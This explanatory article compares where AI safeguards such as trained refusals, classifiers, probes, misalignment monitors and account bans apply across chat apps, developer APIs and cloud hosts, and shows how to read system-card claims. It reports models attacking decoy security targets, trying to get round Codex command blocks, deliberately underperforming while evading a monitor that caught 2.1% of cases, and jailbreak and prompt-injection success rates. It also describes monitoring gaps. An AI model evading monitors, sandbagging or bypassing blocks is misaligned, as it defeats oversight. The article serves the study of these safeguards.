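# How AI Safeguards Differ Between Consumer Apps, Developer APIs and Cloud Hosts

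## How one AI model reaches users, and where its safeguards sit

A large language model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a company's servers, and almost everyone reaches it through a product such as a chat app, a coding tool or a bank's help page. Each of these is an access route. The company that trains the model, called the AI developer, publishes claims about the model's safety, usually identifying it by name. Some of the safeguards behind those claims are part of the model, while others are separate software that a company can run on one access route and leave off another.

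OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, gives the company's view that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". People who use Astra in ChatGPT, call it from their own programs or rent it through a cloud company could each read that sentence as a promise about their own case. The sentence alone does not establish which of these routes it covers.

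### The routes, and who controls each

In a consumer app, one company controls nearly everything. In ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI decides which version of a model answers, what hidden instructions come before the conversation, which tools the model can use and what appears on the screen. A business workspace is much the same app under a company contract. The AI developer still runs it, but the employer's administrator manages the accounts and some of the settings. Control is more divided with a coding tool such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The AI developer writes the tool and runs the model, but the model may be working with files and running commands on the programmer's own machine, under permissions that the programmer or an employer has chosen.

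The developer's API (application programming interface) gives customers the model without the product. A customer's software sends text to the model and gets text back, and the customer writes whatever surrounds that exchange. One API can have several endpoints, which are separate interfaces with their own features, and small differences between them can matter for safety. OpenAI recommends in its developer documentation that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code that shows which requests come from the same end user. The codes do not carry over between APIs, so a customer who already sends them with text requests also has to send them with image requests and with each live voice session.

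A cloud host, such as Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex AI, serves the model to its own customers. They hold accounts with the host, pay it and send it their requests, so there is usually a second company between the AI developer and the user. Google fills both roles when it serves Gemini on Vertex AI. A third party's product, such as a shop's chatbot or a tutoring app, can be built on either an API or a cloud host, and its users may not know whose model is answering. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, names the parties whose interests the model must weigh: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build on its API, and the end users.

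One family of models can be available through all of these routes at once. The web page for Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), which describes the company's defences against misuse, links in its footer to the Claude apps, Team and Enterprise plans, Claude Code, the developer platform, and Claude on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

### Where a safeguard can sit

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, covers safeguards at two levels. A model-level safeguard is behaviour the AI developer trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a weapon. A system-level safeguard is a check outside that trained behaviour, such as a classifier, a monitor or an account restriction. What happens to a safeguard when the model is offered through a new route depends mostly on its level.

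Trained behaviour stays with a model wherever its weights are used. The AI developer shows the model examples of good refusals, or rewards answers that people or other models have judged better, and this training changes the weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. One of OpenAI's tests of Astra measures this layer largely by itself. The company gave models very hard hacking tasks and left decoy targets within reach, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI notes that these figures describe behaviour without the cyber safeguards of normal use, so they should carry over to another route better than results that depend on a classifier. The same post also reports how well Astra can write exploits, but those results reflect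 Daybreak Blue, a special access scheme for security work, rather than the default configuration. Applying a figure from such a post therefore requires knowing which set-up produced it.

Even trained behaviour can differ between routes. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples, can undo a model's refusals, and the Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were enough. A route that offers fine-tuning therefore needs checks that a plain chat app does not. The same weights can also produce different answers to a question depending on the text around it. A model may have learned to answer more freely when it has no instructions, because their absence suggests that a programmer is testing it. Outsiders usually cannot confirm that two routes serve the same weights. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang,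 Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven chat systems with their nearest API equivalents, matching them by name and public documentation because companies do not generally reveal which exact version of a model produces each answer in an app.

A system prompt is text that the model receives before the user's first message. Companies use it to supply facts, set a tone and discourage problematic responses. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with one, and updates to it "do not apply to the Claude API". API customers write their own system prompt or use none. They cannot simply copy the one in the apps, because for its current models Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

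A misuse classifier reads the request, or the answer as the model generates it, and can block it. A company can build one by instructing an ordinary language model to judge the text, or by training a dedicated model, which takes longer to develop but usually costs less to run. It can also fit a probe, a small detector that looks for patterns in the model's internal activity. An API customer or a cloud host can run its own classifier on any text it handles, but a probe has to run where the model runs and generally needs retraining for each new version. A misalignment monitor watches an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps, with tools) for actions outside its user's instructions. The model's weights don't include any of these safeguards, so someone has to connect them on every route.

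Classifiers can also trigger measures short of blocking. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt mid-conversation when a classifier detects that a user may be seeking spam or malware. OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer on its API until the answer passes further checks.

The effect of account enforcement depends on who holds the account. An app account normally belongs to one person, while an API account belongs to an organisation that may have thousands of users of its own. When an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 through the API, OpenAI's published procedure starts with an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI recommends but does not require safety identifiers, which let it block a single end user instead. For users it assesses as higher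 risk, OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests. A cloud customer's account is with the host, and a ban by the AI developer does not automatically close it.

Some misuse is visible only across many exchanges. Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and then searches the summaries for accounts with a worrying pattern, such as an influence operation whose messages look harmless one at a time. This form of abuse monitoring requires records, and whoever holds them can do the reviewing. Under zero data retention, the AI developer does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them, apart from stated exceptions, so there may be little to review.

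Safeguards built as features of a company's own app don't automatically carry over to apps that others build on its API. During the 2024 election in the United States, Anthropic put a banner on Claude.ai that pointed people to reliable voting information; a company with its own app on the API would have had to build one itself. Anthropic also says it compares images uploaded to its "first-party products" with databases of known child sexual abuse material, a statement that doesn't cover products other companies build. Sometimes several routes share a safeguard and only the product feature differs. If Astra's misalignment monitor pauses a task, OpenAI may ask a user of ChatGPT or Codex to review the action before continuing, whereas on the API the task stops.

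Contracts are the safeguard furthest from the model's weights. They forbid certain uses and let a company cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but they block nothing by themselves, and each one binds only the parties to it. Anthropic, for example, has separate consumer and commercial terms. A developer's rules bind everyone who uses the model only if each company between the developer and the user writes them into its own agreements. A company's promises to users can be just as narrow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for model behaviour, commits OpenAI never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose, but only in "first-party deployments like ChatGPT". OpenAI does not break that commitment if an API customer writes a slanted system prompt.

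### One risky request on three routes

Suppose someone asks a model for working code to break into a hospital's network. The table traces this request through a chat app, a customer's product that calls the developer's API directly, and a similar product on a cloud host. It shows schematically where a check could act and who would run it, and does not describe any one company.

| Where a check could act | Chat app | Direct API call | Cloud-hosted call |
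|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | AI developer's terms with the user | AI developer's terms with the customer; customer's terms with its users | Cloud host's terms with the customer, with any rules the AI developer requires; customer's terms with its users |
| Classifier on the request | AI developer | Customer, if it has one; then AI developer | Customer, if it has one; then cloud host |
| System prompt | AI developer writes it | Customer writes it, or there is none | Customer writes it, or there is none |
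| Trained refusal | In the model | In the model | In the model, if the host serves the same version |
| Classifier on the answer | AI developer | AI developer; then customer, if it has one | Cloud host; then customer, if it has one |
| Product feature, such as a warning | AI developer | Customer | Customer |
| Account enforcement | AI developer, against the user | AI developer, against the customer; customer, against its user | Cloud host, against the customer; customer, against its user |
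| Review of stored logs | AI developer, if it keeps them | AI developer or customer, whichever keeps them | Cloud host or customer; AI developer only if it receives the data |

In the chat app, the AI developer handles every safeguard. If its classifier misses a harmful request and the model answers it, the company still has the account and perhaps the log, and can link the two later. A direct API call splits the work between the AI developer and its customer. The customer knows who its user is and what the product is for, while the developer knows what misuse looks like across many customers. Each could easily assume that the other is doing the filtering. When a cloud host serves the model, the AI developer may never see the request. The Frontier Model Forum gives an example of a host in this position, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, where as of mid-2025 authorised Microsoft employees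 reviewed content that automated systems had flagged.

The trained refusal is the only safeguard in the table that stays the same on every route, and it does not stop every disallowed request. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Requests that get past the refusal can be stopped only by the other safeguards in the table, if the route has any.

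### Why the routes differ

Privacy is one good reason for companies not to run the same checks everywhere. A hospital or law firm may have a duty not to leave patient or client records with another company, and the logs needed for abuse monitoring are such records. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as an unsolved trade-off, because logs let developers find patterns that real-time checks miss, but many users do not want anyone to keep their conversations.

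OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. The request about the hospital's network, for example, could come from the team whose job is to test that network, and a filter that checks only the text has trouble distinguishing that team from an attacker. Some AI developers therefore run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a configuration with fewer restrictions.

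In its own app, the AI developer has an account holder and a conversation history to go on. With an API call, it often cannot tell whether the user is an engineer running a test or a fourteen-year-old using a homework app. That uncertainty could justify more caution or less. It is also a reason to leave some decisions to the API customer, who does know. A children's app may want much stricter filters than any general chat product has, and a bank may confine its assistant to questions about accounts. The Frontier Model Forum notes that classifiers and user monitoring may be relevant to companies that build on a model as well as to those that train it, though a given customer may not install them.

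So an API call with no system prompt or banner has fewer layers of safeguards than the app, but its answers are not necessarily worse. Researchers who put the same questions to both routes have found differences in each direction. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences in how Gemini and ChatGPT moderated sensitive statements on the web and through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to people who are losing touch with reality, found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the chat app than through the API. With ChatGPT-5, the gap was much smaller and in the opposite direction, with the app showing more of the harmful behaviours and fewer of the good ones.

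*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports similarly mixed results on sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement. Three of the four models in the study were more sycophantic in the app than through the API. But DeepSeek's "moral sycophancy" was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in the app, the largest difference in the study.

In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the story of a person hurt in a quarrel. Every API reply told the person to get medical care, but fewer replies in the voice apps did, down to 10 of 30 for Grok. However, no API reply asked whether the person was safe, which each model did at least sometimes in an app. These mixed results make it hard to call either route's safeguards weaker. The study used a single story, 30 replies per condition and different model versions on each route, so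 it cannot show that the route caused the differences.

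## Reading a system card for the products it covers

When an AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document that reports the model's safety tests and safeguards at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including jailbreaks, health advice, deception, biology and hacking, and OpenAI used different set-ups for different tests. Some of the card's claims concern the trained model, while others concern ChatGPT, the Codex coding tool or a single endpoint. A reader therefore has to check which access routes each claim covers.

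### Five things to find for each claim

1. The safeguard. Is it behaviour trained into the model, or a separate check that someone has to run?
2. The configuration tested. Which safeguards were on, what instructions and tools did the model have, and did the testers have special access?
3. The routes named. Which apps, tools and endpoints does the developer mention when it describes this safeguard?
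4. The routes left unmentioned. How else can people reach the model?
5. Any later sentence that narrows the claim. Does the developer add an exception further on, in an appendix or in a correction?

If the developer doesn't mention a route, the reader can't tell from the system card which safeguards apply to it. For example, OpenAI names no cloud host in the Astra card, so the card provides no evidence of whether a host runs OpenAI's classifiers, its own or none. The reader can record "not stated" and ask the host. It would be a mistake to record "no safeguard" or to assume that a claim about "Astra" covers every service that offers it.

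### The procedure on one claim about Astra

OpenAI begins the card with its most important safety points, including that it has added misalignment monitoring to "all tool-using inference involved in our external deployment of Astra". Inference means running the model, so this seems to include every customer whose AI agent uses tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a web page summarizing the launch claims, contains the same sentence.

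This is a system-level safeguard, and most of the evidence that it works comes from other systems. OpenAI measured how often Astra could evade both monitors built for particular tests and parts of the internal system that watches OpenAI's training runs and its employees' coding work. OpenAI modelled the external system on this internal one. It gives no detection rate in its description of the external system, and it warns that the monitor may miss bad behaviour or step in too late.

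OpenAI names the routes only in a much later section of the card, where it lists Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API, one of its endpoints for developers. In the same passage, it says that it does not apply the monitor to Astra in Chat Completions, another endpoint, because the model cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. The *Safety overview* omits this exception. The broad sentence may still be literally true, since OpenAI also has no current plans to offer Astra without reasoning, which could mean that Astra never uses tools in Chat Completions. But a reader can work that out only by combining three widely separated passages.

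Other sentences that narrow a card's claims are vaguer. OpenAI says it may respond to an account that looks dangerous by adding monitoring, blocking more requests, restricting some capabilities or banning the account. It says the thresholds and practices "vary by product surface", meaning the app or interface in use, but doesn't describe the differences. A customer can tell that API enforcement may differ from ChatGPT enforcement, but not which is stricter.

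The fifth step also includes the change log, because a card can change after launch. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI had corrected Astra's health scores, which had come from a misconfigured test, and rerun slightly updated versions of several alignment tests. In the test with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol's attack rate is 56% in *Path to Astra*, 55.4% in the main part of the card and 59.6% in the updated version. The differences are small, but two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the test.

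OpenAI has also added whole products to the card. In one new appendix, OpenAI says that two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, have the safeguards described in the older GPT-5.6 card. A claim about Astra's safeguards therefore may not apply to every GPT-6 product. By late November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also listed a GPT-6.1 Terra addendum to the Astra card and a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber.

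### What was switched on during the tests

OpenAI ran its Production Benchmarks on Astra without system-level safeguards, to check the model's underlying behaviour. The benchmarks are difficult conversations modelled on real use, and OpenAI chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The error rates therefore do not measure how often Astra fails in ordinary use.

The jailbreak tests were also run directly on the model. In the most severe biology category, Astra refused 98.2% of the attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. Part of that gap exists because OpenAI had used attacker programs to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned the test. OpenAI says that these figures measure one layer of protection, and that classifiers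 make jailbreaks much harder in normal use.

OpenAI ran its deception tests without the standard instructions that all of its own products give the model, which are meant to discourage deceptive behaviour. One test gave the model tasks that would normally need a web search, but no search tool, and OpenAI counted how often the model failed to admit that the tool was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. This set-up is closer to a bare API call than to ChatGPT, so the result may be more useful to an API customer than to a ChatGPT user.

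Some tests measured how a model responded to a safeguard rather than how well the safeguard worked. In Codex's Auto-review feature, a second model checks certain commands and blocks those it judges unsafe. OpenAI started each test just after such a block and watched what the model did next. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's compliance with blocks is trained behaviour and should carry over to other coding tools, but Auto-review is part of Codex, and other tools may have no similar check.

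OpenAI kept its under-18 protections on when it tested Astra's behaviour with under-18 users, so those scores apply where the system knows or has predicted the user's age. It tested difficult conversations about self-harm and violence both with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. A route that does not link a user's conversations could not supply that context, so the result without it is the relevant one.

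Outside testers also used several configurations. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, switched off the production classifiers to measure what Astra knows about biology. It measured refusals with a safeguarded configuration, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. OpenAI doesn't say which app or endpoint that configuration corresponds to.

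The exploit-writing chart in *Path to Astra* shows how Astra performs with Daybreak Blue access on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. OpenAI mentions the special access in a note, and anyone who misses it will overestimate what an ordinary account can get from Astra. Readers who apply the jailbreak scores to ChatGPT will also underestimate how much the whole product blocks.

The card's most useful result for this purpose comes from tests that OpenAI ran with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI put models in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data. The policy cut the rate of these outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Much of Sol's safety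 in these tests therefore came from text that a customer could leave out, while most of Astra's seems to come from training. OpenAI calls the version with the policy the "default for users" but doesn't specify which routes supply it, so API customers who write their own instructions should start from the figure without the policy.

### Which results carry over

A score for the model alone carries over to another route better than a score for a protected product does, because it depends on fewer conditions. The other route must still serve the same weights, without further fine-tuning. The model's instructions, tools and tasks should be similar to those in the test, and so should its reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much it works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI reports many of its alignment results at maximum effort, so a customer who chooses a lower setting to save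 money is using the model under different conditions from those tests.

A model-only score is not a reliable minimum for the products built on that model. A product can score worse than the model alone, even when the added instructions come from the model's developer. Anthropic (2026) gives an example in its Transparency Hub, a site with summaries of its safety tests. It tested how models behave when a simulated user tries over several messages to get help with election misinformation or voter intimidation. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, behaved appropriately throughout 93% of conversations through the API with no added instructions, and 87% on claude.ai with Anthropic's standard system prompt. A customer's instructions may be far less careful than Anthropic's.

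Applying a protected product's score to another route requires all the same assumptions and several more. The other route must run the same classifiers with the same thresholds, and give them the same information about the user and the conversation. Usually none of this is public. For instance, the four private companies that tried to jailbreak Astra and its safeguards used a special testing API that showed them which stage of the system had blocked a request. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. That is good evidence about the safeguards connected to the testing API, but it applies to a customer's endpoint only if the same safeguards run there.

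OpenAI did check this kind of assumption once, for dots, the always-on agents it launched at the end of September. Dots run on Astra, but their harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, is different from Codex's. OpenAI sent a set of cyber requests through both harnesses. The safeguards blocked 92% of exploit-development and red-teaming requests in each, and 87.5% of requests for high-risk cyber activity in dots versus 85% in Codex. This is direct evidence that the safeguards behave similarly in the two products, but the comparison covered only OpenAI's own products, not an API customer's product or a cloud host.

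The same tool can also carry different risks for different people. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past Codex tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, using the real Codex harness and system prompt. A monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about its own use of Codex, because outside customers bring different work. The results may therefore not apply to an ordinary Codex user.

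### How Anthropic's documents compare

OpenAI names the routes that its misalignment monitor covers, but doesn't name the route for most of its test results. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic often gives separate results for the API and claude.ai, but its summaries describe important filters without naming a route.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of its answers to political requests through the API and 60.2% on claude.ai, where the system prompt tells it to engage even-handedly across viewpoints. A company that builds a news app on the API should expect a rate nearer the lower figure unless it writes similar instructions. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes judged users' bodies from photographs, commenting in one case on whether a waist was slim enough for modelling. Anthropic reports that the default system prompt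 on claude.ai, which API customers do not receive, reduced the problem.

A test result that names a product can also mislead. Claude Haiku 5.5, working in Claude Code, refused 84.3% of requests for harmful cyber work such as writing malware. Unless it notes otherwise, Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it adds in its products, so this figure describes the model in the Claude Code harness and may not match the refusal rate that users of the finished product see.

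The same distinction helps reconcile two of Anthropic's statements about Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model comes with the safeguards developed for Anthropic's most capable models. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, without production safeguards, the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models evaluated in Claude Code and computer-use tests. The launch statement is about the safeguards Anthropic adds to the model, but it doesn't name the routes on which they run, so a customer would need to find out whether its own route has them. These safeguards also don't cover the whole 5.5 family. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the biology safeguards of the older Opus 5, which restrict less research than those on Opus 5.5.

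Anthropic uses the names Fable and Mythos to distinguish two configurations of the same model. Its *Announcements* page dates the latest pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to 9 November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company as describing them as "the same underlying model", with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and restricted access to Mythos. The separate names make the second step easier, since a reader can see that a Mythos result may not describe Fable. For example, Anthropic ran its catastrophic-risk tests for the previous pair on Mythos 5.1 to measure what the model could do without the additional safeguards. The names are not enough to complete the third step. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Fable 5.2 blocks most cybersecurity tasks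 and is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but this doesn't establish that the blocks work identically on all three clouds.

Anthropic used to publish a list that made the fourth step easier to check. Its Transparency Hub summary for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has an "Access Surfaces" field that lists claude.ai, Claude Code, the Anthropic API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure AI Foundry. The field doesn't show which safeguards ran on each surface. The summaries for Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have no such field.

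The table applies the five steps to six claims.

| Claim | Safeguard | Configuration tested | Routes named | Routes unmentioned | Narrowing sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra refuses jailbreaks | Model-level | Model alone | None | All | Measures only one layer |
| OpenAI: a monitor checks Astra's tool use | System-level | Mostly internal monitors | Codex, ChatGPT, Responses API | Cloud hosts | Excludes Chat Completions |
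| OpenAI: misuse filters work in dots | System-level | Filters on, in two harnesses | Dots, Codex | API, cloud hosts | None |
| Anthropic: Haiku 5.5 handles election conversations safely | Model-level, plus a system prompt in the app | With and without the standard prompt | API, claude.ai | Claude Code, cloud hosts | None |
| Anthropic: Haiku 5.5 refuses harmful coding requests | Model-level | Claude Code harness, no product safeguards | Claude Code | API, claude.ai, cloud hosts | Leaves out product safeguards |
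| Anthropic: classifiers limit weapons help from Opus 5.5 | System-level | Capability tests ran without them | None | All | None |

An empty "routes named" cell matters less for a model-level safeguard than for a system-level one, so the gap is modest in the first row and much larger in the last.

Broader rankings of openness are a poor substitute for reading a system card. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 scored companies on 100 points of disclosure, including how they distribute their models and what safeguards they describe. The average score fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI fell in between. The index found companies especially secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release. A high score suggests that a company discloses a lot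 in general, but the company could still fail to state whether a particular classifier runs on a particular cloud.

### Does naming a gap help attackers?

Companies have a serious reason not to fill in every cell of such a table. Announcing that an endpoint has no monitor would show attackers which one to use. For similar reasons, OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers. It also withholds the names of software in which Astra found flaws that may still be unpatched.

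Even so, OpenAI published the Chat Completions exclusion, and the card contains more sensitive admissions than that. In one coding test, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose and avoid detection. The first layer of its production monitor caught 2.1% of the cases. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Having published this, OpenAI can hardly argue that a plain list of covered endpoints is always too dangerous to publish.

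Attackers can also find some gaps by sending the same request to two endpoints and comparing the answers. A hospital or school choosing a supplier is much less likely to do that, so not disclosing which products a safeguard covers may hide more from customers than from attackers. The argument for secrecy is stronger for details that outsiders can't easily observe, such as the exact score at which a classifier blocks a request or the pattern of behaviour that triggers a review.

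OpenAI could disclose the gap in Chat Completions with little risk because the endpoint also limits what Astra can do. Announcing a missing monitor on an endpoint with full tool use would be riskier. In that case, the developer could tell affected customers privately while it fixes the problem, which would protect them better than a broad public claim that leaves out the exception.

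## Comparing misuse filters in the app, the coding tool and the API

OpenAI uses misuse classifiers to catch jailbreaks that get past Astra's trained refusals. These classifiers cover cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The system card describes them without distinguishing between ChatGPT, Codex and the API, but OpenAI's instructions for customers explain what happens on each route when a classifier acts and who loses access afterwards.

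### How the filters work

Suppose a user disguises the earlier request for code to break into a hospital's network well enough that Astra begins to answer. While the model generates text, activation classifiers, which are probes of the kind described earlier, check its internal activity for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. If they find one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The answer then either resumes or ends. Because a false alarm usually means a short wait for an innocent user rather than the loss of the whole answer, OpenAI can let the probes react to weaker signs than it would if they blocked text themselves.

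OpenAI first used this arrangement with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. It reserves the system for "higher risk use cases" but doesn't specify which routes or customers that includes.

The other real-time filter covers all conversations and has two tiers. The first is a fast classifier that decides only whether the content concerns one of the two subjects, so it could flag a student's harmless question about how viruses spread. Flagged content goes to the second tier, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model matches the answer to a category in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk.

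This saves computing power because the slower model processes only a fraction of the traffic, but a request that the first tier misses never reaches the second. OpenAI reduces that risk by running several first-tier classifiers, any of which can send a request to the second tier. Some are based on the model's internal activity, and others were developed from the classifiers OpenAI used with GPT-5.5.

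The reasoner also blocks some help that Astra would give. For users outside the trusted access programme, this includes help with large-scale automated searches for software flaws and with exploits that chain several flaws together. In biology, it includes help troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

Stricter filtering blocks more harmless requests. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguarded configuration refused only 66.2% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, a smaller share than Astra's, but it allowed 99% of harmless requests, compared with 95.3% for Astra's.

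Account enforcement deals with misuse that a filter can't see in a single conversation, such as an attack spread over several sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI sends accounts that pass a risk threshold, for instance through repeated attempts to chain exploits, for deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It also gives the monitors more context for accounts it considers high risk. How well this works depends on whether OpenAI can tell that two requests came from the same person, which is easier on some routes than on others.

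### What happens when a filter acts

OpenAI's help article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that ChatGPT, Codex and the API all use extra automated safeguards for some of these requests. *Cybersecurity checks*, an OpenAI page for API customers, says that the API's cyber safeguards differ from those in Codex. The page names two specialist models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, but the safeguards apply to any API model that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cyber risk. That should include Astra, which is rated Critical.

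On the API, a customer whose traffic crosses the cyber threshold can temporarily lose access to the model, and its requests then fail with the error code `cyber_policy`. In Codex, OpenAI instead sent high-risk requests for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to its Codex page *Cyber Safety*. The programmer still got an answer, along with a notice that a different model had written it.

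That description predates Astra, and OpenAI has since changed the experience. In a help article from June 2026, when GPT-5.6 was current, OpenAI described a notice in Codex that a request needed additional checks. The user could wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model that did not use these checks. In late November, OpenAI still listed rerouting to a fallback model as a possible outcome for cyber requests, "depending on the surface", but did not specify Codex. An Astra user in Codex may therefore face a delay, a block or a weaker model.

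The option to retry with Luna shows that filters can differ between models on the same route. The notice appeared for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the first two models with activation classifiers, so it is probably the part of that system that users see. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Luna the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Luna, so it may lack those classifiers too. A customer who switches to a cheaper model should check whether the filters change too.

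The table compares OpenAI's published procedures. The first column combines the June article with the older Codex page, so some details may have changed for Astra.

| | ChatGPT and Codex | API: cyber | API: biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published threshold | None | None | None |
| What the user or developer sees | A delay notice, then the answer or a message that OpenAI can't show it; in Codex, possibly a weaker model | `cyber_policy` error | Delayed answer, an error or an `identifier blocked` error |
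| Warning | Notice during the check | Warnings and human review before OpenAI cuts off one end user | Email to the organisation |
| Who is affected | The account | One end user or the whole organisation | One end user or the whole organisation |
| How long it lasts | Temporary, but new risky activity extends it | Seven days, unless OpenAI restores access sooner | OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual end user |
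| How to contest it | Feedback button or command; Support for repeated blocks | Support | No appeal for an individual block |

Under the API's biology procedure, there are usually seven days between a warning and the loss of access, while under the cyber procedure the loss of access itself lasts seven days. A customer that mistakes the cyber period for a grace period could find its product offline on the first day.

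The system card and the API page also describe blocking differently. In the card, OpenAI says that the reasoner blocks high-risk answers in all conversations. On the API page, it describes blocking individual cyber requests as an additional measure for customers with zero data retention. Other customers can't tell from this whether a suspicious request will fail immediately or only count towards a suspension, so they should plan for both.

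Users can often tell which kind of safeguard stopped them. A refusal from the model itself is usually trained behaviour, which should carry over when the same model is accessed another way. An error code, a long pause or a notice about a fallback model comes from a separate system, and these safeguards will probably change when a company moves its work from Codex to the API.

A customer building its own coding tool should also expect to lose some protections that belong to Codex. Codex can confine the model's commands to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but OpenAI treats this as separate from the API's cyber safeguards. The customer has to supply the sandbox and decide which commands need approval.

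### Why safety identifiers matter

OpenAI can link a person's activity in ChatGPT and Codex through their account. It said in a June article that sending many risky requests could trigger extra checks on everything the account sent to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to hacking or biology. Once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, activity in Codex could slow a ChatGPT conversation, and vice versa.

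On the API, the customer must supply any information that tells its end users apart. Suppose a tutoring company has 50,000 students and one of them keeps asking for help with a cyberattack. If the company attaches a safety identifier to each request, OpenAI can cut off that student. If it doesn't, OpenAI may suspend the company, and all 50,000 students would lose the service.

OpenAI recommends making the identifier by hashing an email address or internal user number, which turns it into a code that doesn't reveal the original. If the company's software creates a new identifier for every session, a persistent attacker will look like several unrelated users, and OpenAI will have little to act on except the company's account.

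Even when customers are careful, someone who uses two companies' apps will normally have two unrelated identifiers, so OpenAI can't easily connect their attempts as it can when one account uses both ChatGPT and Codex. A blocked person can also get a new identifier by opening another account with the same company. OpenAI asks its customers to prevent this, so the block's effectiveness depends partly on how well each customer checks new accounts.

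An identifier can expose the person it represents to a suspension or block. A cyber suspension is temporary and Support can lift it early, but a biology block applies to all of OpenAI's models, and the company says it can't currently reverse one. OpenAI reserves biology blocks for violations it is highly confident about, but a customer should still warn its users that they could be blocked, especially if they are biology students or researchers whose normal questions come closer to what OpenAI prohibits.

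### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed them for models that might give significant help to people with only basic scientific training. It expected such a person to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can keep using because they work on most questions in a subject.

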